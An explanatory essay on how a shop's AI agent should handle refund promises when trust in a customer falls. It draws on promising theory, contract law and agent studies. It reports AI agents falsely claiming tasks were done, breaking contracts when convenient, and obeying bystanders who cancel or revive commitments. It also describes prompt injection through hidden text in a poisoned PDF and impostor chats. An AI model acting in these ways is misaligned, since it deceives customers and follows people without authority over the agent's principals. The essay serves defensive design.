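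The idea comes partly from moral philosophy. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines someone standing on another person's foot. Any bystander could point out that the pain is bad, but the person in pain can also demand that the other move, because the claim belongs to them. By the same reasoning, the refund is Dana's to insist on or give up, and her brother's good reasons for not wanting it don't count as her giving it up. She also doesn't lose the claim merely because the shop has started to doubt her character.

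Wei and colleagues built 1,440 scripted workplace chats. In each, a staff member asks the assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering equipment when a quote arrives, and the assistant promises to do it. Most chats include a later message meant to cancel the request. The researchers varied who sent this message (the requester, a colleague the requester had put in charge, another colleague, the requester's manager or a bot) and whether it was a direct instruction, a hint or a second-hand report. They also varied whether the condition was met soon afterwards or much later, and whether a written policy explained who may cancel.

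An agent can make two opposite mistakes here. It can drop a promise on the word of someone without standing, or it can carry out a promise that the creditor has already released. The table gives results without the written policy, on the 1,080 chats that the researchers kept for testing:

| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise for someone without standing, without asking the creditor | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Obeyed a bystander who revived a cancelled promise |
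|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 19% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 58% | 36% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

The fourth column is a baseline for forgetting. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its 61% mostly reflects forgetting.

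The smaller models often acknowledged a cancellation and then carried out the promise a few turns later. The larger ones kept track of the conversation but did what the latest speaker told them. When a colleague with no authority to cancel a promise did so directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. But when a colleague only implied that the task was unnecessary, gpt-6.1-sol checked with the person it had made the promise to in 92% of runs.

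The one-paragraph written policy largely fixed the larger models' deference. Wrongly dropped promises fell from 64% to 21% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% with gpt-6.1-sol. The policy didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out promises they had been released from, because they had lost track of the release. With the policy, gpt-6-luna did this more often (49% instead of 21%).

Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger, a record of each promise, its creditor and its current status, which the model updated itself and saw after every message. The figures show how often each model responded correctly, including telling the creditor when it had to:

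| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 27% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 43% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 39% | 63% | 73% |

With a ledger, four of the five models carried out promises they had been released from in 6% of runs or fewer. But without the policy, they also recorded between 42% and 85% of messages from people without standing to cancel as valid cancellations, then followed the faulty record. Using the ledger and policy together worked best for every model, though only gpt-6-luna's gain over the policy alone was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

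The chats were synthetic, and most runs used a single sample. One of the six kinds of promise in the test set also left out text the agent needed, which accounts for every promise gpt-6.1-sol dropped without a cancellation.

The study tests release from commitments, not downgrades in trust. Everyone in its chats is a legitimate colleague, and the agent never has a reason to doubt the creditor, so the percentages don't predict what an agent would do with Dana's refund. Some of the lessons still apply. The agent should check a stranger's warning about Dana rather than treat it as an instruction to drop the refund. The shop also needs to record that a refund is on hold, who put it on hold and why, because a model may forget. As with flags, only the shop's own software should write that record.

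A hold belongs to the shop, so only its staff or a check they have chosen should be able to lift it. Five of the six models usually obeyed a bystander who said "go ahead after all", so a thief could try the same thing on a suspended refund.

### What makes a promise binding

On Wednesday the shop has second thoughts, but Dana wants her money, so she won't release the shop from its promise. Whether the shop may back out anyway depends on what made the promise binding, and there are three main positions.

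**A promise still binds the promisor, whatever they learn later.** *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) strongly supports this view. Many philosophers think promises exist so that people can know what others will do, but Owens points out that a prediction can supply the same information without creating the same duty. Someone who predicts that they will attend a demonstration should warn others if the prediction turns out wrong, but someone who promises to attend has to attend.

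Owens explains the difference by saying that people want authority over what others do as well as information about it. If you promise me a lift home, you give me the authority to decide whether you must drive me. I keep that authority even if you later learn that the walk would do me good, which might have been a reason to change your mind if you had only announced an intention.

On this view, learning on Wednesday that Dana returns a lot of clothes doesn't entitle the shop to drop her refund. If new information always let the shop reconsider, its promise to her would have been only a forecast. Promises can still give way to very strong reasons. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's rival principle, which Owens quotes, makes an exception for "special justification", but an inconvenient fact about a customer's habits would hardly qualify.

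**A promise obtained by deception was never binding.** Owens's own theory supports part of this. He holds that people take on a promise only if they mean to bind themselves. He discusses a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the woman beside him is standing in for his fiancée. If the mistake wasn't his fault, he surely has no duty to the stand-in that would prevent him from marrying his fiancée the next day.

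An impostor in Dana's chat is in the same position as the stand-in. The agent meant to bind the shop to Dana, so the impostor has no claim. Dana doesn't gain one from that conversation either, because she wasn't there to accept the promise, and Owens holds that a promise is valid only if the promisee accepts it. She may still be entitled to a refund under the shop's ordinary returns policy.

A customer who really is Dana but lies about the lining needs a different argument, because the shop did mean to bind itself to her. According to the PhilArchive abstract of Owens's later paper *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise* (2007), an invalid promise is one that the promisor can break without wronging the promisee. The abstract describes two explanations of why deception invalidates a promise. On the fault account, it does so when the promisee was wrong to obtain the promise that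 way. On the injury account, it does so when obtaining the promise that way wronged the promisor. A lie told to get $240 out of the shop meets both tests. Both accounts require the misconduct to be the promisee's, so a stranger's hidden text in a PDF doesn't invalidate a promise to an innocent Dana.

Threats work similarly. Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, argues that a coerced promise carries no moral force. Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, describes the dominant view that the coercer has no right to have such a promise kept, and discusses Seana Shiffrin's argument that the promise can still change the victim's moral position if the victim proposed it. Pressure can also invalidate a release from a commitment. Dougherty (2019) holds that consent given under certain kinds of duress doesn't free the other party from its duty. If someone bullies Dana into typing "forget the refund",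 the shop still owes her the refund.

The practical weakness of this position is that the shop decides whether Dana deceived it, and it saves $240 if it decides she did. Suspicion of deceit therefore can't have the same effect as proof.

**A promise binds only within the authority that the principal gave.** A promise gives away part of someone's freedom to decide, and on Owens's account only that person can give it away. If the shop never allowed its agent to offer more than the purchase price, the agent's promise of $2,400 gives away a decision that belongs to the shop. Researchers who model commitments between software agents reach a similar result. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Empty Commitments* that an agent can't directly commit another party, so "a colleague will call you back" doesn't commit any colleague unless the agent can assign the call.

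This protects the shop from an agent that someone has manipulated, but Dana can't see the agent's instructions. A company could let its agent promise freely, keep the promises that suited it and disown the rest as unauthorized. The position is fair only if the customer knew about the limits or should have guessed them. A $2,400 refund on a $240 coat is an obvious mistake, but $15 for return postage isn't.

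### Rules that courts already use

The law has long had rules for what happens when one side of a deal loses confidence in the other. Those below come mainly from the United States. Courts have not settled how all of them apply to AI agents, but the rules are useful models because people have argued over them for decades with money at stake.

**Demanding assurance.** Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US law on the sale of goods, lets a worried party pause without cancelling:

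1. One side has reasonable grounds to feel insecure about the other's performance.
2. It may demand adequate assurance in writing.
3. Until it gets that assurance, it may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable, but only performance for which it hasn't already received the agreed return.
4. If the other side gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, 30 days at most, the law treats it as having repudiated the contract.

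The limit in the third step matters for Dana. Before she posts the coat, the shop could reasonably ask for more proof before accepting a return. After the warehouse has scanned it, the shop has what it bargained for and can't use a general worry about Dana to keep both the coat and the money. It may still check where the refund is going.

The rule also protects the creditor. She learns that there is a problem and can end the pause by addressing it. A party that suspends without reasonable grounds risks being in breach itself.

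Open Casebook's *Defenses* includes a New York case in which an inventor accused a man named Delman of promising to manufacture and promote the inventor's machines without intending to. The court listed the elements of fraud as representation, falsity, scienter (knowing the statement is false), deception and injury. A detector's flag is at most weak evidence of one or two of these.

In US law, a contract obtained by fraud is usually voidable, meaning it stands until the deceived party chooses to undo it. That party can lose that right by carrying on with the contract after discovering the fraud. A shop that learns on Wednesday that Dana's photographs are fake should act promptly instead of waiting to see whether the deal turns out well.

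Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, a party deceived by an outsider's lie can normally undo the contract, but not if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and has given something of value or materially relied on the deal. A promise brought about by a poisoned PDF closely matches this situation. If Dana knew nothing of the hidden text and has sent back her coat, the shop should bear the loss.

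Under the US doctrine of apparent authority, a person can bind an organisation that has led others to reasonably believe the person speaks for it. This lasts until outsiders no longer have good reason for that belief, even if the organisation has secretly withdrawn the person's authority. Suppose a supplier cancels its software ordering agent's authority at 17:00 but tells nobody, and a shop accepts an order from the agent at 17:20. If courts treated the software like a human buyer, the supplier would probably have to honour the order. If the supplier warned the shop at 17:30, an order at 17:40 wouldn't bind it. A stranger can't bind the supplier just by claiming to represent it, because the belief has to come from something the supplier did.

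In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision came from a small-claims body and rested on negligent misrepresentation, not on a contract. Still, a shop that removes its agent's refund tool but lets the agent keep telling customers that refunds are coming should expect to be held responsible for those statements.

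Paying for Dana's postage wouldn't make up for cancelling a valid refund. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, someone who makes a contract owes the other party the performance they expected, not just protection from the harm of relying on it.

### Paying to withdraw

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed another solution for automated negotiation, called leveled commitment contracts. The parties agree on a price for withdrawal when they make the deal, and either can then leave by paying it, without having to prove anything.

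Suppose the shop's agent agrees to pay $2,000 in advance for stock from another company's agent. If the seller is honest, the shop will make $300 on it, and if the seller is a fraud, it will lose the $2,000. Withdrawing costs $100. With a probability p that the seller is a fraud, going ahead is worth

300 × (1 − p) − 2,000 × p = 300 − 2,300p

and withdrawing is worth −100. The shop should withdraw once p exceeds 400 ÷ 2,300, or about 17%. With the shop's earlier detector, one flag (15%) wouldn't quite justify leaving, while two independent flags (77%) would. The fee makes the shop take its suspicion seriously enough to pay for it, and compensates an honest seller if the suspicion was wrong.

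Sandholm and Lesser recognised that each party may put off withdrawing in the hope that the other will leave first and pay the fee. They showed that contracts with a withdrawal fee can still benefit both sides, and can make deals possible that neither would accept if they could not withdraw.

Two changes would adapt the scheme to falling trust. The shop should pay the fee into a neutral account until the doubt is resolved, because otherwise it might pay $100 to a fraudster it was right to suspect. The shop's software should also add the clause from a template, because agents may not think to include it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current language-model agents failed to include useful contingencies in the contracts they negotiated, and did worse overall than a simple rule that makes concessions.

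Paying a fee to withdraw works for deals that neither side has started to perform. It doesn't work once Dana's coat is back in the warehouse, because any fee below the $240 the shop owes her would let it settle the debt for less than the full amount.

### Why the shop can't always keep or always cancel

A shop that honoured every promise would be predictable but easy to defraud. When Dana reported the theft of her phone, the thief's approved refund was still in the queue. Honouring the approval would have sent the thief $240 that the shop still had. Under that policy, a deceiver would only need to fool the agent until it approved a request, and any check between the approval and the payment would be useless.

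*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the risks from agents that interact with one another. It suggests research on limiting agents' power to commit themselves and on keeping humans involved. As a simple limit, the shop can let its agent say that it has requested a refund, but allow only the order system to issue the message promising one, after it has run its checks.

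Cancelling every promise whenever trust falls would hurt honest customers, because most of the customers the shop's detector flags are honest. If each flagged customer had a refund outstanding, the shop would break more than five promises to honest customers for every promise it cancelled to a dishonest one.

Canceling earlier commitments whenever trust falls would also let outsiders undo them. Suppose the shop has reserved its last coat in Dana's size for her, and someone else wants it. That person could open a chat in her name and ask for her full card number, which would trigger a flag. If the flag cancels the reservation, they can then buy the coat. A rival company could void a deal between two agents in the same way, by sending one of them a document that makes the other look dishonest.

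The shop's own agent might misuse the rule too. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* found that language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient, although keeping them would have secured the gains from the deal. Forbidding breaches in the prompt and having the agents deal with each other repeatedly reduced the breaches, but the agents often got substantially less value. If any suspicion were enough to end a commitment, such an agent would have an excuse to leave every bargain that turned out badly. Someone other than the negotiating agent should therefore decide whether a suspicion is serious.

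A better rule is for the agent to suspend a commitment when it doubts the other party, and cancel it only if the doubt is proven right. This removes most of what the attacker would gain, because Dana's coat stays reserved while the shop checks. The suspension needs a deadline that repeated flags of the same kind can't extend. Otherwise the attacker could keep her from ever getting the coat by raising the same suspicion every day.

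The shop can often avoid the choice by keeping the promise in a form that only an honest party would want. For Dana, that is a refund to the original card. If the shop still has doubts when the deadline passes, it should refund that card.

### Causes and stages

The shop's response should depend on why trust fell and how far along the promise is. A payment is "promised" until the creditor has done her part or the payment has entered the queue, and "under way" after that.

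| Why trust fell | Promised | Under way | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Cancel, because the impostor has no claim. Ask the real account holder what she wants. | Hold the payment and contact the real account holder. Pay only in a form that reaches her. | Try to recover the money from the impostor. Whatever the shop owed the real customer, it still owes. |
| Doubtful intent | Keep the promise and ask for assurance before the customer commits herself. | Carry on unless there is evidence of deceit about this deal. Allow staff a short, fixed time to look. | Leave it alone. Reopen it only with proof of fraud. |
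| Revoked credential | If the permission merely ended, the promise stands, and a current contact confirms it. If someone stole the credential, treat promises made since the theft as made to an impostor. | Continue if the permission merely ended and the creditor still wants it. After a theft, hold. | Work completed before an ordinary revocation stands. Review everything since a theft. |
| Contaminated context | Keep promises made before the agent read the material. Work out later ones again from a clean context. | Hold briefly and check the amount and destination against trusted records. | If the money went to a stranger, the shop still owes the creditor. If she was overpaid in good faith, the shop may have to bear the loss. |

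The cases in the middle column are the hardest, because both delay and payment can harm someone. The shop should compare the two harms. Holding a $240 refund for a day does little harm to most customers, so a modest doubt about the destination justifies the delay. A supplier that has already delivered $50,000 of goods may need the payment to cover its wages, so the shop should have much stronger grounds for delaying it.

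In the last column, the shop usually can't undo the action, so it has to decide whether to ask for its money back. It should ask people who deceived it, but be slower to ask people who didn't, especially if they have already spent the money, reasonably believing it was theirs.

### Dana's promised refund

The right response on Wednesday depends on what happened.

If Dana asked for her full card number again, the doubt is about her intentions. The refund promise still stands, because the shop pays only after checking the return. The warehouse will open the parcel on Thursday. If the coat is inside, the shop refunds the original card that afternoon. If the box is empty, the condition has failed and the shop owes nothing. Her earlier request may still be a good reason to refuse to send the refund to a new card in this chat.

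Perhaps Dana phones, proves who she is, and says she never asked for a return. A housemate had used her account on Monday and sent the coat back. The housemate has no claim on the shop. Dana owns the coat, so the shop should ask whether she wants it back or wants the money. The refund can wait until she answers, though paying her original card would do little harm even if that turned out to be the wrong choice.

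If she reports that she lost her phone on Tuesday, the shop revokes her passkey. Monday's promise still stands because it came before the loss, but the shop should check the terms against its record from Monday. It should ignore any change made since Tuesday, including a new card for the refund, until she has confirmed it. If the phone had already gone missing on Sunday, the shop couldn't be sure who accepted the promise and would treat the case like the housemate's.

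The shop might instead discover that Monday's context wasn't clean, because the agent had read a note it saved from the poisoned PDF. The software then checks whether the order record, the staff decision and Dana's own messages support a $240 refund to her original card. They do, so the promise stands. Suppose the agent had also offered $15 for postage because the hidden text suggested it. Dana had no reason to doubt such an ordinary offer and chose a more expensive courier because of it. The shop should pay the $15. If the agent had offered a $2,400 refund, she would have had good reason to doubt it, and the shop would owe her only $240.

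In the worst case, the refund has already gone to the stranger's card ending in 9921. The shop still hasn't discharged its commitment, which was for $240 to reach *Dana's* card, so it has to pay again and try to recover the first payment itself. Using a payment processor doesn't change this. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, treats a debtor who delegates a commitment as still ultimately responsible for it.

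### What to tell the creditor

A customer who doesn't know that her refund is on hold can't provide the assurance that would release it, and may make plans that depend on the money. Dana's message might read: "Your $240 refund is on hold while a member of staff checks it. They will decide by noon on Friday. You can speed this up by logging in here. Your return is still valid."

That message covers what has changed and what hasn't, who will decide and when, and what she can do. As with any downgrade, the agent leaves out what triggered the check, but it shouldn't invent an innocent cause, such as a delay at the bank. If she believed that, she would wait instead of logging in, and would have good reason to distrust the shop afterwards.

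When the doubt is about identity, the person in the chat may not be the one owed the refund. The shop should send the full message to contact details it had before the doubt arose, and tell the person in the chat only that the refund needs a further check. If it said "the account holder has reported a theft", the thief would know to hurry.

The agent must also be able to do what the new message says. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. They gave models 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and counted three kinds of failure: empty promises, false claims that the task was done, and promises the agent could have kept with a tool it didn't use. When they had no tools and no information about their own limits, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol failed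 in 4.4%, though it judged its own replies.

A downgrade can produce the same problem in the middle of a session. The agent could keep its promise "I'll make sure you get your refund" on Monday, but not after the software removed the tool on Wednesday. Telling the models about their limits nearly halved the open models' failures when they had no way to act, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better. For the shop, this means creating the staff review before the agent mentions it and blocking any message that promises a decision nobody has scheduled.

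The shop can also word its commitments more carefully at the start. Owens observes that a speaker can state a firm intention and add that it isn't a promise, which leaves a duty to warn but not to perform. The agent could tell Dana on Monday that it *expects* the shop to approve the refund and will let her know. That is honest while the decision is open. Using this wording for everything would be unfair, because Dana needs to know whether the shop is committed before she decides whether to post a $240 coat. The shop can't add the qualification on Wednesday, after she has acted.

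When the check ends, the shop should tell Dana the result even if it is good, since she may still be holding off on other plans. If the shop cancels the refund, it should return the coat or explain why it can't, give the general reason for cancelling, and tell her how to challenge the decision. Singh's context group hears appeals between debtor and creditor, and Dana needs a similar appeal because the shop decided for itself whether it owed her the refund. She could go first to a senior member of staff who wasn't involved, then to her card issuer or a small-claims court.
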